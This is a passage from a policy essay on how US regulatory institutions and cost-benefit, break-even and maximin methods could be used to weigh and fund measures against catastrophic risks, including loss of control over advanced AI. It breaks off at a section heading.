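OIRA has sometimes pushed agencies to act. John Graham, whose research on life-saving measures Heinzerling had criticised, ran the office under President George W. Bush and began sending "prompt letters", which were public requests for an agency to take up a particular problem. Livermore counts a dozen. In one, OIRA asked the road safety agency to look at rules on off-centre car collisions, and in another it asked OSHA to study the benefits of requiring defibrillators in workplaces. The most successful was probably a request to the Food and Drug Administration to go ahead with trans fat labels on food. Graham also used a letter to ask agencies to review several dozen existing rules that OIRA considered inefficient.

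The results were modest. Livermore thinks the letters probably led agencies to adopt some important rules, or to adopt them sooner. He also admits that the letters may have taken staff away from more valuable work. An agency could easily dismiss a letter as the personal opinion of whoever was running OIRA.

Graham's letters are weak evidence about AI. He could support his requests with statistics because car crashes, cardiac arrests and heart disease kill many people every year. Nobody has tested whether such a letter would persuade an agency to act on a danger that has never killed anyone.

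President Obama took a more systematic approach, issuing an executive order that told agencies to review their existing rules. OIRA, then under Sunstein, set deadlines for submitting plans. The agencies identified several hundred changes that were expected to save billions of dollars on net. This suggests that agencies do more in response to a presidential order with a timetable than to occasional letters. But they were mostly looking for ways to cut costs, which is easier than addressing a new danger.

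Livermore's proposed Catastrophic Risk Review would combine the two methods. The president would order it, OIRA would run it with an interagency group, and the public could suggest dangers and remedies. It would begin with the backlog of neglected catastrophic risks and then update its work regularly. It could recommend research funding or new laws as well as regulations. Livermore wants Congress to pay for extra staff because OIRA is already overstretched.

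He also wants the review to choose measures by their net benefits rather than by a precautionary principle, partly because OIRA's authority rests on cost-benefit analysis. He asserts that worthwhile measures against nearly all these catastrophes, including those from advanced AI, are available now and would pass today's tests. But he gives no calculation for AI, and making one would be difficult.

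### Ranking two AI dangers

In an invented example, faulty medical advice from chatbots kills 200 people a year, and hospital records confirm the figure. Loss of control over a very powerful AI system could kill all 8 billion people on Earth, with an unknown probability *p* each year. A risk-priority body that ranks dangers by expected deaths multiplies the number of people each danger would kill by its annual probability. The two dangers rank equally when 8 billion × *p* = 200, which makes *p* one in 40 million.

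If the true chance is one in a million, the second danger causes 8,000 expected deaths a year, 40 times as many as the first. If the chance is one in a billion, the second danger causes eight, and the chatbots cause 25 times as many. Experience can't show which danger is larger, because even if the risk stayed the same every year, it would take about 120 million years without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the annual chance was below one in 40 million.

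The body doesn't need to know *p* exactly, only whether it is above one in 40 million. Most people who take the danger seriously would put it far higher, and that may be enough to justify examining the danger closely. But so low a threshold raises Wiener's problem of endless imagined doomsdays again. A body that followed this rule strictly could fill the top of its list with conjectures and leave the 200 confirmed deaths near the bottom.

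Remedies also have to be ranked separately from dangers. If a $10 million programme would prevent half of the chatbot deaths and nobody knew how to reduce *p*, the money should go to the programme, even if the other danger were much larger.

### Why catastrophes cannot be judged one at a time

Even if the body somehow learned all the probabilities and costs, it could not simply approve every measure whose benefit exceeded its cost. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck find in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that ordinary cost-benefit analysis works for projects too small to affect the whole economy, such as a dam, but can fail for projects that take a large share of what a society consumes.

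In the simplest case, two catastrophes are certain to happen on a future date unless prevented, and each would halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and on that date. Consumption today is 1. The welfare score is −(1/consumption now + 1/consumption later), and a score closer to zero is better. Under this formula, a loss of a given size lowers the score more when people have less.

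| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1.00 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Each measure costs 35% of consumption and looks worthwhile on its own, because people would give up as much as 40% to prevent one catastrophe while still facing the other. Yet the best choice is to prevent only one. Paying for the first measure leaves people poorer, so they feel any further sacrifice more. They would then give up only 33% of their remaining consumption for the second measure, which is less than the 35% it costs.

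Martin and Pindyck show that it can also be wrong to deal with the worst catastrophe first and then see what else is affordable. In one of their examples with three catastrophes, preventing the first offers by far the largest benefit over its cost, but the best policy is to prevent the other two and accept the first. Small measures that are each worth their cost may also not all be worth taking together. If society faces a large number of catastrophes, and preventing each is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, it should prevent 17 of them under the same welfare formula and leave the rest.

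This result does not count against most AI rules. Testing a model before release costs a tiny fraction of national consumption, so a regulator can judge it in the usual way. The result would matter for a policy such as a decades-long worldwide halt to advanced AI, if the halt sacrificed a large part of future growth. The simple formula also fails for human extinction, because consumption would be zero and the calculated loss would be infinite.

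Martin and Pindyck's work supports having one body review risks across agencies. They note that preventing one catastrophe may help prevent another, as when measures against nuclear terrorism also make bioterrorism less likely. Similarly, a safeguard that stops an AI model from helping to design a virus reduces both AI risk and pandemic risk. An AI regulator working alone might overlook the reduction in pandemic risk, and a health agency might never hear of the safeguard.

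### Powers to prompt as well as restrain

An AI version of Breyer's group would need OIRA's power to send back a rule that does more harm than good. To prompt new action as well, it would have to examine dangers that no agency had taken up. It could publish a list of these dangers with a range of probabilities for each, as Kuran and Sunstein's website would have done. If a range was as wide as the one in the invented example, the group should say so instead of giving the danger an exact rank.

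It would also need something stronger than a prompt letter. The law could require an agency, once it received a request, either to propose a measure by a fixed date or to publish its reasons for refusing. Courts could enforce the deadline. McGarity reports that in the 1980s OSHA issued nearly all its health standards only after a court had ordered it to take up the subject and reach a decision. That sounds far more hopeful than Livermore's view of lawsuits over delay, but many of the environmental laws McGarity had in mind contained specific deadlines, and a judge can tell more easily that a date has passed than that a delay is unreasonable. Congress should therefore write the deadline into the law.

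The group would need its own evidence because it couldn't rely on agencies' analyses, as OIRA largely does. An agency with no plans for AI wouldn't have any to send. Much of the relevant evidence is test results held by AI companies, so the group would need a legal right to see them and a budget for independent tests. If it found that no agency had authority over a serious danger, it should be able to ask the president to put one in charge or tell Congress that a new law was needed.

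Ranking risks does not by itself redirect money. Breyer suggested that money for cleaning up waste dumps would do more good if it were spent on saving trees in Madagascar. McGarity answered that the government had no way to send it there, so in practice this was an argument for doing nothing. An AI risk group would have the same problem. If it blocked a testing rule that would have cost companies $50 million, the companies would keep the money, and none of it would go to vaccines. The group would need a formal role in the federal budget so that it could at least request money for the dangers it ranked highest.

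Finally, the group's members would need protection from the industry and the White House as well as from public alarm. Livermore notes that officials may try to keep a good reputation with future employers, which for AI specialists would often be the companies under review. Banning members from joining such a company for some years after they leave would help, but it would also make recruitment harder. How far Congress can protect the group's head from dismissal by the president is a legal question that also affects the current AI bills. Whatever the answer, the group should have the right to publish its rankings without White House approval, so that the public would know if a president ignored a warning.

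## Cost-benefit analysis of measures against AI catastrophe

Livermore did not calculate whether measures against an AI catastrophe would be worth their cost, but other researchers have tried. Their estimates of how much to spend range from nothing to trillions of dollars a year, and most of the difference comes from numbers that nobody has measured.

### How an agency prices a rule

Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, requires agencies to estimate the costs and benefits of major rules and send the analysis to OIRA. The order remains in effect (Shapiro 2025, *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*). The instructions for the analysis are in Circular A-4, a guide from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), and OMB's primer *Circular A-4, Regulatory Impact Analysis* lists the steps.

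Suppose an agency wants outside laboratories to test every frontier AI model before release. Its analysts first forecast what would happen without the rule, which is called the baseline. If companies already pay for most of this testing, the analysts count only the costs and benefits of the testing the rule would add. They also compare alternatives, such as testing only the largest models. For each alternative, they estimate the consequences over a set period and put a dollar value on as many as they can. They discount future amounts, describe the consequences they cannot put in dollars, and report how uncertain the totals are.

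Deaths enter the calculation through the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. American agencies mostly infer such sums from the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million, according to Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

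The result also depends heavily on the discount rate. At 7% a year, a $10 trillion loss ten years from now counts as about $5.1 trillion today, and the same loss 50 years from now as only $340 billion. At 2%, the figures are $8.2 trillion and $3.7 trillion. The choice of rate therefore matters much less for people who expect an AI catastrophe within a decade than for people who expect one in 50 years.

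The EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Additional Reconsideration Standards of Performance* (2026) is a current example of the format. It covers proposed changes to standards for oil and gas sites and gives the projected economic gain from 2027 to 2050 in discounted dollars. It lists the projected increases in emissions in a separate table and discusses some provisions only in words. An AI catastrophe of unknown probability would probably also be discussed only in words, which a busy official could easily overlook beside a total in dollars.

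### The version in force in 2026

Agencies in 2026 follow the 2003 version of Circular A-4. OMB replaced that version in November 2023 with one that set a default discount rate of 2%. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* explains that the new version also recommended a global view of costs and benefits and allowed analysts to give more weight to effects on poorer people. In early 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version. In *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative objects that the law requires peer review of such guidance, and that nearly ten months after the order nobody had called for any.

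The 2003 version uses discount rates of 3% and 7%. The higher rate comes from the 1992 text of a companion circular on federal programmes, which budget director Vought restored in April 2025 with the memo *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*. The 2003 version also concentrates on costs and benefits to people in the United States, who are about 4% of the people who would die in a human extinction.

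For rules with yearly effects of $1 billion or more, the 2003 circular calls for a formal analysis of the probabilities of different outcomes. If the science is too uncertain for that, analysts may present separate scenarios without saying how likely each one is. The circular offers little guidance on catastrophes. Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) describes harms without reliable probabilities as a major blind spot of cost-benefit analysis, and calls OMB's guidance on such harms vague.

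Another 2025 executive order makes worst-case analysis harder to defend. Agencies should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" scenarios only where the law requires it or the scenario is otherwise pertinent, according to the order as quoted in Bergeson & Campbell's *President Signs EO to Restore Gold Standard for Science*. The White House's *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, which is the text of the order, criticises the use of a worst-case climate projection as if it were a likely outcome. An AI regulator could argue that a catastrophe is plainly pertinent to a rule meant to prevent it, but an official who wanted to leave the catastrophe out of the analysis could cite the same order.

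### Paying $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the economist Charles Jones, builds on a calculation using the value of a statistical life. If that value is $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. This is more than a year's American GDP per person, which is about $85,000, but it buys protection for all the years a person has left, perhaps 40 or more. Spread over the 10 to 20 years in which the danger might arrive, it comes to between 5% and 10% of income a year, without accounting for whether the spending would work.

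Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by cutting back economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He does not claim that 4% was the right amount.

In his model, one person stands for the whole population and divides income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. Extinction either happens or does not happen at the end of a period of several years. If the person spends *x*, the probability of extinction is

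δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−α*x*)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α measures how quickly spending removes that share. The best fraction of income to spend, *s*, then satisfies

*s* / (1 − *s*) = η × δ × *V*

where η is the percentage fall in the risk for each 1% increase in spending, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 a year each, so a $10 million life is worth around 180 years of consumption. Jones suggests 0.01 as a low value for η. With a 1% risk, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, and the best fraction is about 1.8% of income.

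Jones's full calculation assumes a 1% risk at the end of ten years. It assumes that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. It gives no weight to future generations. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, or about $13,000 per American, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

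| Assumption changed | Best yearly spending, % of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A statistical life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 |
| One future generation, as large as today's population, counts too | 29.5 |

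Every figure is above 5%, which makes the result look more robust than it is. Jones shows that the optimal level of spending falls to zero when ξ × *T* × *W* is less than about 1. Here ξ is the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, *T* is the number of years until the danger arrives, and *W* is what people would pay to remove all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. His main assumptions give 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. The government should spend nothing if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, which lowers the product to 0.3, or if spending is a fifth as effective, which lowers it to 0.6.

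Jones also ran the model 10 million times with assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges. The average result was 8.1% of GDP, but a third of the runs gave zero. When he allowed risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and about one run in eight gave zero.

The answer depends mainly on the size of the risk and how much of it spending can remove. Jones's 1% is low compared with a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate was 5% or 10% depending on the question, but those estimates are only opinions. The figure for how effective spending would be has even less support, because no country has tried spending a large share of GDP on AI safety. Drawing that figure at random represents the uncertainty but does not reduce it.

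The extrapolation to $100,000 is also questionable. A worker's choice to accept $1,000 for a one-in-10,000 risk does not show what she would pay to avoid a risk 100 times as large, and many people do not have $100,000. Jones's model partly corrects for this, because each further sacrifice hurts people in the model more as their consumption falls.

### A $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley test one package of measures instead of looking for the ideal budget. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the chance of such a catastrophe from AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war at about 1.85% over a decade. On those estimates, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one during that decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

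Shulman and Thornley think their package would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and cut the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. On average, that would save 181,500 American lives, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, or $646 billion when discounted at 7% a year for ten years. They used the lowest official value of life and the highest discount rate, and left out everyone abroad. If only Americans already alive count, the benefit is still about $517 billion.

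Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave future generations out of their analysis. If extinction is terrible mainly because it would prevent trillions of future lives, a government should impose extreme costs on living people for a tiny reduction in the risk. Voters would not accept that, and many do not share the premise. Shulman and Thornley find that people's ordinary concern for their own survival already justifies spending far more than the United States does. Jones reaches the same conclusion by a different route.

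The weak point is the estimate that the package would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit the present evidence, and to consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000. Nobody can check this, though it sounds modest. AI also accounts for at most $10 billion of the package, and most of the rest is for defences against biological threats. Unlike the AI spending, those defences can be justified without forecasting an unprecedented disaster. A pandemic as bad as Covid-19 happens about once a century and cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of one by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year.

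The AI part is cheap. On their cautious figures, spending $10 billion on AI safety would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by about one in 65,000.

### How much must a rule reduce the risk?

That last figure comes from a break-even analysis, which calculates how much a rule must reduce a risk for its benefits to equal its costs. Circular A-4 recommends a version of it when analysts cannot put a value on an important benefit. The method doesn't require them to estimate the danger first, but someone must still judge whether the required reduction is believable.

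After the attacks of September 2001, the US Office of Management and Budget used its *Draft 2003 Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits* to ask the public how agencies should analyse homeland security rules. Analysts could estimate what a screening rule would cost and how much damage an attack would do, but they had no reliable figure for the chance of an attack. The Department of Homeland Security therefore calculated how many attacks some of its rules would have to prevent to justify their cost. For example, a rule that costs $200 million a year breaks even if it prevents a $10 billion attack once every 50 years.

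Cost-benefit analysis can also reveal excessive spending. In 2011, political scientist John Mueller and engineer Mark Stewart calculated that the increase in domestic security spending since 2001 would break even only if it stopped more than four attacks a day on the scale of the failed Times Square car bomb, an implausibly high number.

A hypothetical AI rule costs $10 billion a year and guards against an event that would kill one million Americans. If each life is valued at $10 million, the loss would be $10 trillion. The rule's yearly cost is 0.1% of that loss, so it would break even if it lowered the event's yearly probability by 0.1 percentage points.

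Whether that is plausible depends on how likely the event would be without the rule. If the yearly chance is 1%, the rule has to cut it by a tenth. At 0.2% it has to cut it by half, and at 0.05% the rule's costs exceed its benefits even if it works perfectly. A rule that costs only $50 million a year has to lower the yearly chance by just one in 200,000. An agency could reasonably approve the cheaper rule while its experts still disagreed about the probability, but it would need much better evidence for the expensive one.

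Wiener's problem of endless doomsdays returns when the possible loss is larger. If the same $10 billion rule guards against the death of all 330 million Americans, it needs to lower the yearly chance of that outcome by only about one in 330,000 to justify its cost, and no test could detect so small a change.

### McGinnis's case against regulating now

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, argues that cost-benefit analysis counts against regulating AI now to reduce existential risk, because restrictions would delay the technology's benefits while their effect on the danger is speculative. In his 2010 essay *Accelerating AI*, he argued that a worldwide ban would be too hard to verify, and that a country that held back its own research could lose ground to its enemies. He preferred public funding for research into safe AI.

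Some economists' work supports McGinnis's caution. Jones found in an earlier paper that if AI reduces mortality, people may rationally accept quite large risks to get it, because a delay would mean the deaths of people it would have saved. He also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, who suggest that it may be best to speed up growth to get through a dangerous period more quickly. Jones's estimate of 15.8% of GDP does not refute McGinnis's argument, because Jones takes the development of AI as given and asks only how much to spend on making it safer.

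Competition from abroad also weakens the case for a national rule. In the invented case, an American rule must remove a tenth of the danger to break even at a total yearly risk of 1%. If half of that danger comes from other countries' systems, which the rule cannot affect, it must remove a fifth of the danger at home.

One reply to McGinnis is Wiener's point that waiting has value only if people can learn before the harm is done. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, whom Jones also cites, show that it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology if its harms are irreversible. Another reply is that regulation need not mean a ban. Tests and incident reports cost little compared with the benefits of AI, and they produce the evidence McGinnis says is missing. His objections are strong against a costly halt by one country but weak against inexpensive rules that mainly produce information.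 He also favors safety research, which is close to the AI part of Shulman and Thornley's package.

### When the worst case dominates the total

Most everyday quantities, such as people's heights, cluster around an average, and extreme values are very rare. Extreme changes in stock prices are more common. Phillips-Robins reports that the largest monthly rise in the S&P 500 share index between 1871 and 2021 was 50.3%, while the expected maximum under a normal bell curve with the same average and spread is about 16%. A distribution in which extreme events are this common has a fat tail.

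The economist Martin Weitzman applied the idea to climate change. Scientists estimate a 90% chance that a doubling of carbon dioxide will cause two to five degrees of warming, which leaves about a 5% chance of more than five degrees. Warming above six degrees is very unlikely if the probabilities follow a bell curve, but if the tail is fat, the chance of more than ten degrees is over 1%. Both curves can fit the same 90% range, so evidence about ordinary outcomes is of little use for estimating the chance of the worst ones.

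Weitzman's "dismal theorem" shows that this can make the expected loss infinite. In Martin and Pindyck's example, the welfare score is −1 divided by consumption. Suppose there is a 1% chance that consumption falls to a tenth of its present level, a 0.1% chance that it falls to a hundredth, a 0.01% chance that it falls to a thousandth, and so on. The scores in these cases are −10, −100, −1,000 and so on. Weighted by its probability, each case lowers the expected score by 0.1. Because the list never ends, the expected loss is infinite, and the calculation implies that society should give up almost all its income to avoid it.

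William Nordhaus, another climate economist, answered in 2009 that this result holds only in the special case where the tail is very fat and consumption near zero counts as infinitely bad. A society that followed such a formula would give up nearly everything to remove a tiny chance of ruin from an asteroid, and no society does. Nordhaus also argued that people can learn about a danger and change course before the worst happens. This argument is good for slow warming but weaker for an AI system that escapes control within days.

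Jones avoids the infinite loss by putting a finite value on life. Phillips-Robins agrees that extinction cannot be infinitely bad, since people accept some risk of death in exchange for other things. But he points out that any limit on the loss is partly arbitrary, and that the result of the analysis may depend heavily on the limit chosen.

### Numbers with written reasons

Phillips-Robins wants agencies to do the calculation anyway and then defend the result in words. In 2022, he could find no public cost-benefit analysis of regulating hostile or misaligned AI. He proposed amending Circular A-4 to cover catastrophic risks, adding non-binding principles, and issuing an executive order. Under the principles, agencies would not dismiss a danger merely because its probability fell below an arbitrary threshold. Under the order, each relevant agency would send OIRA a yearly plan with expert estimates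 of the dangers in its field and proposals for reducing them.

He prefers this to a precautionary principle, including the maximin rule that Sunstein favours for some catastrophes. AI might help cure terrible diseases or might destroy humanity, so officials cannot decide whether to build it just by trying to avoid the worst outcome. They also cannot use that rule to choose among several partial safeguards.

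The written reasons are meant to stop regulators from basing a decision solely on a tiny probability of an enormous loss. Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction at at least $600 trillion. At that figure, removing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is worth $600 million, even if someone made up the probability. Some scientists once suggested that particle accelerators had a minute chance of destroying the Earth, and a regulator who relied only on this calculation might have banned them.

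Phillips-Robins argues that officials should trust an estimate less when it is very uncertain and far out of line with what similar measures have achieved. A claim that a policy will save ten lives may be plausible, but a claim that it will save billions suggests an error. This is sensible, but it should not be used to reject every large estimate, because the benefits of preventing a real catastrophe would also be far out of line with those of ordinary policies.

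Written reasons can be as unreliable as invented numbers, since a skilled lawyer could write a convincing page for or against almost any AI rule. To be useful, the reasons should break the danger into steps that others can check, much as nuclear engineers do for reactor accidents. For an AI model that might help someone make a pathogen, the agency could report whether novices did better in tests with the model than without it, whether the safeguards held, and which later steps remained difficult. Critics could then dispute a particular step, and the agency could change its estimate when new test results came in.

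### Restraint, neglect and exaggeration

Cost-benefit analysis can favour regulation, as it did with leaded petrol, and The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* (2026) argues that experience has increasingly shown this. The result depends largely on the analysts' choices. Farber argues in *Regulatory Blind Spots* (2026) that the Trump administration's agencies seem blind to key benefits of the rules they are rolling back. An agency with the opposite leanings could justify a vast AI safety programme by assuming a high probability of extinction.

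Under federal practice in 2026, the most likely error on AI is neglect. One reason is the gap that Livermore identified, and another is that the total under the 2003 guide leaves out most of the potential victims. The accounts that OIRA keeps under Trump's deregulation order also make neglect more likely. They record costs and cost savings at a 7% discount rate, according to OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, so an AI testing rule that fell under the order would appear as a cost even if it prevented a disaster.

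Exaggeration is more likely in models such as Jones's, where a few guessed inputs can justify spending more than a tenth of GDP. Setting a national budget from such a model would be a mistake, but its zero-spending test is useful because it shows what evidence would change the answer. An agency could do the same on a smaller scale by requiring break-even figures from both supporters and opponents of a rule. Supporters would have to explain how the rule could achieve the reduction in risk needed to break even, and opponents why it could not.

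## Sunstein's maximin rule for catastrophes without known probabilities

Some dangers are too uncertain even for break-even analysis. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, defends the maximin rule for some catastrophes without known probabilities and mentions AI as a possible case. He had earlier wanted institutions that resist public alarm, but he is willing to recommend strong precautions against the worst of these dangers.

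Sunstein reached this view in stages. In 2007 he set out several versions of a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, which *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Farber, 2022) summarises. The mildest version only requires regulators to take very unlikely catastrophes into account. A stricter one adds a margin of safety, much as people buy insurance, and the size of the margin depends on its cost. Under the strictest version, the maximin rule, officials identify the worst-case scenario and try to eliminate it.

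Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the strictest version of the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it is likely to make people worse off, but he finds it attractive in four situations. In two of them, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already support eliminating the worst case, because that case is either fairly likely or so bad that even a tiny chance of it matters. The other two are fat tails and Knightian uncertainty, and the 2024 article concentrates on Knightian uncertainty.

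### When there is little to lose

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates the rule with a choice between two options. Option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot. Option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. You don't know the odds. Under maximin, you choose B, because its worst outcome is better than A's. If you knew that A was almost certain to pay and B almost certain not to, you might prefer A.

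John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, thought it suited only unusual situations with three features: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, the chooser cares very little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the other options could lead to outcomes that nobody could accept. Rawls thought the case for the rule was strongest when all three were present to the highest degree.

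Gardiner turned these conditions into a precautionary principle for regulators and added that the threat must be realistic. This requirement helps with Wiener's problem of endless doomsdays. But calling a threat realistic means roughly judging that its probability is not negligible, and an availability cascade can make a remote threat look realistic. Officials who follow maximin therefore still need the peer review and other checks that Kuran and Sunstein proposed in 1999.

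Gardiner thought climate change and genetically modified crops both met his conditions, and Jon Elster recommended maximin for nuclear power. Sunstein says the crop and nuclear examples now look badly out of date, and he takes this as a warning about applying the rule to particular technologies.

Sunstein also separates pure Knightian uncertainty from bounded uncertainty, in which people know only that a probability lies within some band. A band from 1.99% to 2% is close to ordinary risk, but with a band from 1% to 99%, people know almost nothing.

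### Weighing the best case against the worst

In one of Sunstein's examples, a cautious option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, a bolder option has a best outcome of 15 and a worst of −6, and nobody knows the odds. Maximin selects the cautious option because −5 is better than −6. Maximax, the opposite rule, selects the bolder one because 15 is better than 10. Sunstein thinks the choice should depend on what the numbers stand for. If the difference between −5 and −6 is a minor inconvenience, it would be odd to give up a large gain to avoid it, but maximin looks much better if the difference is a matter of life and death.

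A rule named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz allows for positions in between. It gives the worst outcome a weight α between 0 and 1, and gives the best outcome the rest:

score = α × worst outcome + (1 − α) × best outcome

The cautious option scores 10 − 15α and the bolder one 15 − 21α.

| α | Cautious option | Bolder option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (maximax) | 10 | 15 |
| 1/2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 5/6 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
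| 1 (maximin) | −5 | −6 |

The cautious option wins only when α exceeds 5/6, so that the worst outcome gets more than five times the weight of the best. In Sunstein's other, more lopsided example, allowing a new technology might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million, compared with a ban. Maximin would ban the technology, but the Hurwicz rule would do so only if α is above about 0.995.

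Farber, a law professor at Berkeley, recommends this method to regulators in *Uncertainty* (2012) as the "α-precautionary principle". Officials would identify the best and worst outcomes plausible enough to consider, then decide how much weight to give each. Farber likes the method because politicians and the public can follow it, so experts cannot hide a value judgement inside a technical model. OMB could publish a standard α and ask agencies to explain any important departure from it. This would make it harder for an agency to be pessimistic about technologies it dislikes and optimistic about others.

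Farber applies the method to climate change with a very optimistic α of 0.01. He supposes that warming might bring a $1 trillion benefit at best and a $1,000 trillion loss at worst. Doing nothing then scores as a loss of about $9 trillion, so large investments in prevention are still worthwhile. He recommends less caution about nanotechnology, because its benefits could be extraordinary. He would restrict uses that expose the public until more is known about the dangers, but would not stop research. AI is more like nanotechnology than climate change, because its benefits could also be extraordinary.

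The climate figure also depends heavily on the choice of worst case. An official who thought the loss could be ten times larger would get about $99 trillion instead of $9 trillion with the same α. People who disagree about AI would probably also disagree about the worst plausible outcome, and a standard α would not resolve that disagreement.

Farber does not think regulators should rely on one formula. The guidance he drafted for agencies, which Legal Planet reproduces, suggests that they consider the α method along with others such as robust decision making. In robust decision making, analysts use a computer to test a policy under hundreds or thousands of assumptions. They look for the conditions in which it fails, revise the policy to deal with them, and test it again. The aim is a policy that does reasonably well in most futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

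### Four objections to maximin

One objection is that maximin is trivial. If $1 would remove an unknown chance of catastrophe, everyone would pay it without needing a theory. Sunstein accepts that real precautions rarely require so small a sacrifice. Eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean giving up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He therefore doesn't require, as Rawls does, that the gains be almost worthless. He asks how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. This amounts to a rough cost-benefit analysis without probabilities.

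Economists' second objection to Rawls was that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow maximin. Suppose one option offers a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a 0.0001% chance of something terrible. The other offers a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin selects the second option, which seems absurd. Sunstein answers that the example includes probabilities, while maximin is for cases without them. He concedes that the objection can succeed under bounded uncertainty. If officials know that the chance of disaster is between 0.02% and 0.05%, for instance, an unqualified maximin rule could require them to eliminate the risk at almost any cost.

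Milton Friedman poses a more basic challenge by denying that Knightian uncertainty exists. Sunstein agrees with Friedman that people's choices imply probabilities, but not that those probabilities are informative. Sunstein's two Labrador retrievers also act on judgements about cars and strangers, so their choices imply probabilities too. If someone draws from an urn of blue and green balls in unknown proportions, the decision to draw is no evidence of what the proportions are.

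This is a good answer to Friedman, but it also creates a problem for the Hurwicz rule. With two outcomes, giving the worst a weight of 5/6 leads to the same choice as giving it a probability of 5/6. Sunstein rejects as arbitrary the old advice to treat every outcome as equally likely, and in his example that advice is the same as setting α at one half. An official can defend α as a policy on how cautious to be, but not as knowledge about the danger.

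Sunstein takes most seriously the objection that pure uncertainty is rare, and he largely concedes it. Regulators can usually give a range, such as a 1% to 5% chance of catastrophe, and with a range they can often use ordinary methods, including break-even analysis. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, they should adopt it without knowing more. He still thinks that exceptional cases arise, including some that people face now.

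AI may pose a catastrophic risk whose probability is unknown. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a group of worried experts put it at 25%. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that even the 25% is ambiguous. It could mean that the evidence counts 25% for a catastrophe and 75% against, or that it counts 0.1% for and 0.3% against and the expert is ignorant about the remaining 99.6%. The ratio is one to three in both cases, but on the second reading the uncertainty is close to pure. Lohn suggests asking experts separately how strong the evidence is on each side, which would help a regulator decide whether to consider maximin.

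### Miracles and crowded budgets

Sunstein also stresses that maximin has limits. A new technology may offer what he calls miracles, extraordinarily large benefits whose probability is low or unknown. A regulator who considers only worst cases or only miracles will get a distorted picture. If two options have similar downsides and one has a far better upside, Sunstein would follow maximax instead. An AI system that might cure several major diseases could therefore justify a risk that a slightly better search engine could not.

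Spending on one danger also leaves less money for others. Suppose a country faces 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability and 20 lesser hazards of known probability, and removing any one of the 40 would cost a twentieth of its budget. If it followed maximin for each possible catastrophe, it would have nothing left for the lesser hazards, even if one were a deadly epidemic with a 90% chance of arriving that year. Martin and Pindyck's work on several catastrophes at once raises a similar problem.

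Sunstein has no formula for the hardest cases, and he ends his article with what he calls a "mildly desperate" request for help, especially from decision theorists. But when a catastrophe is a genuine possibility, its probability is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, even if some later prove unnecessary. This is compatible with the 1999 article, which opposed costly rules based on poor evidence of small harms. An official could refuse to ban the floor sealant and still support strong measures against an engineered pandemic.

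### Does AI qualify?

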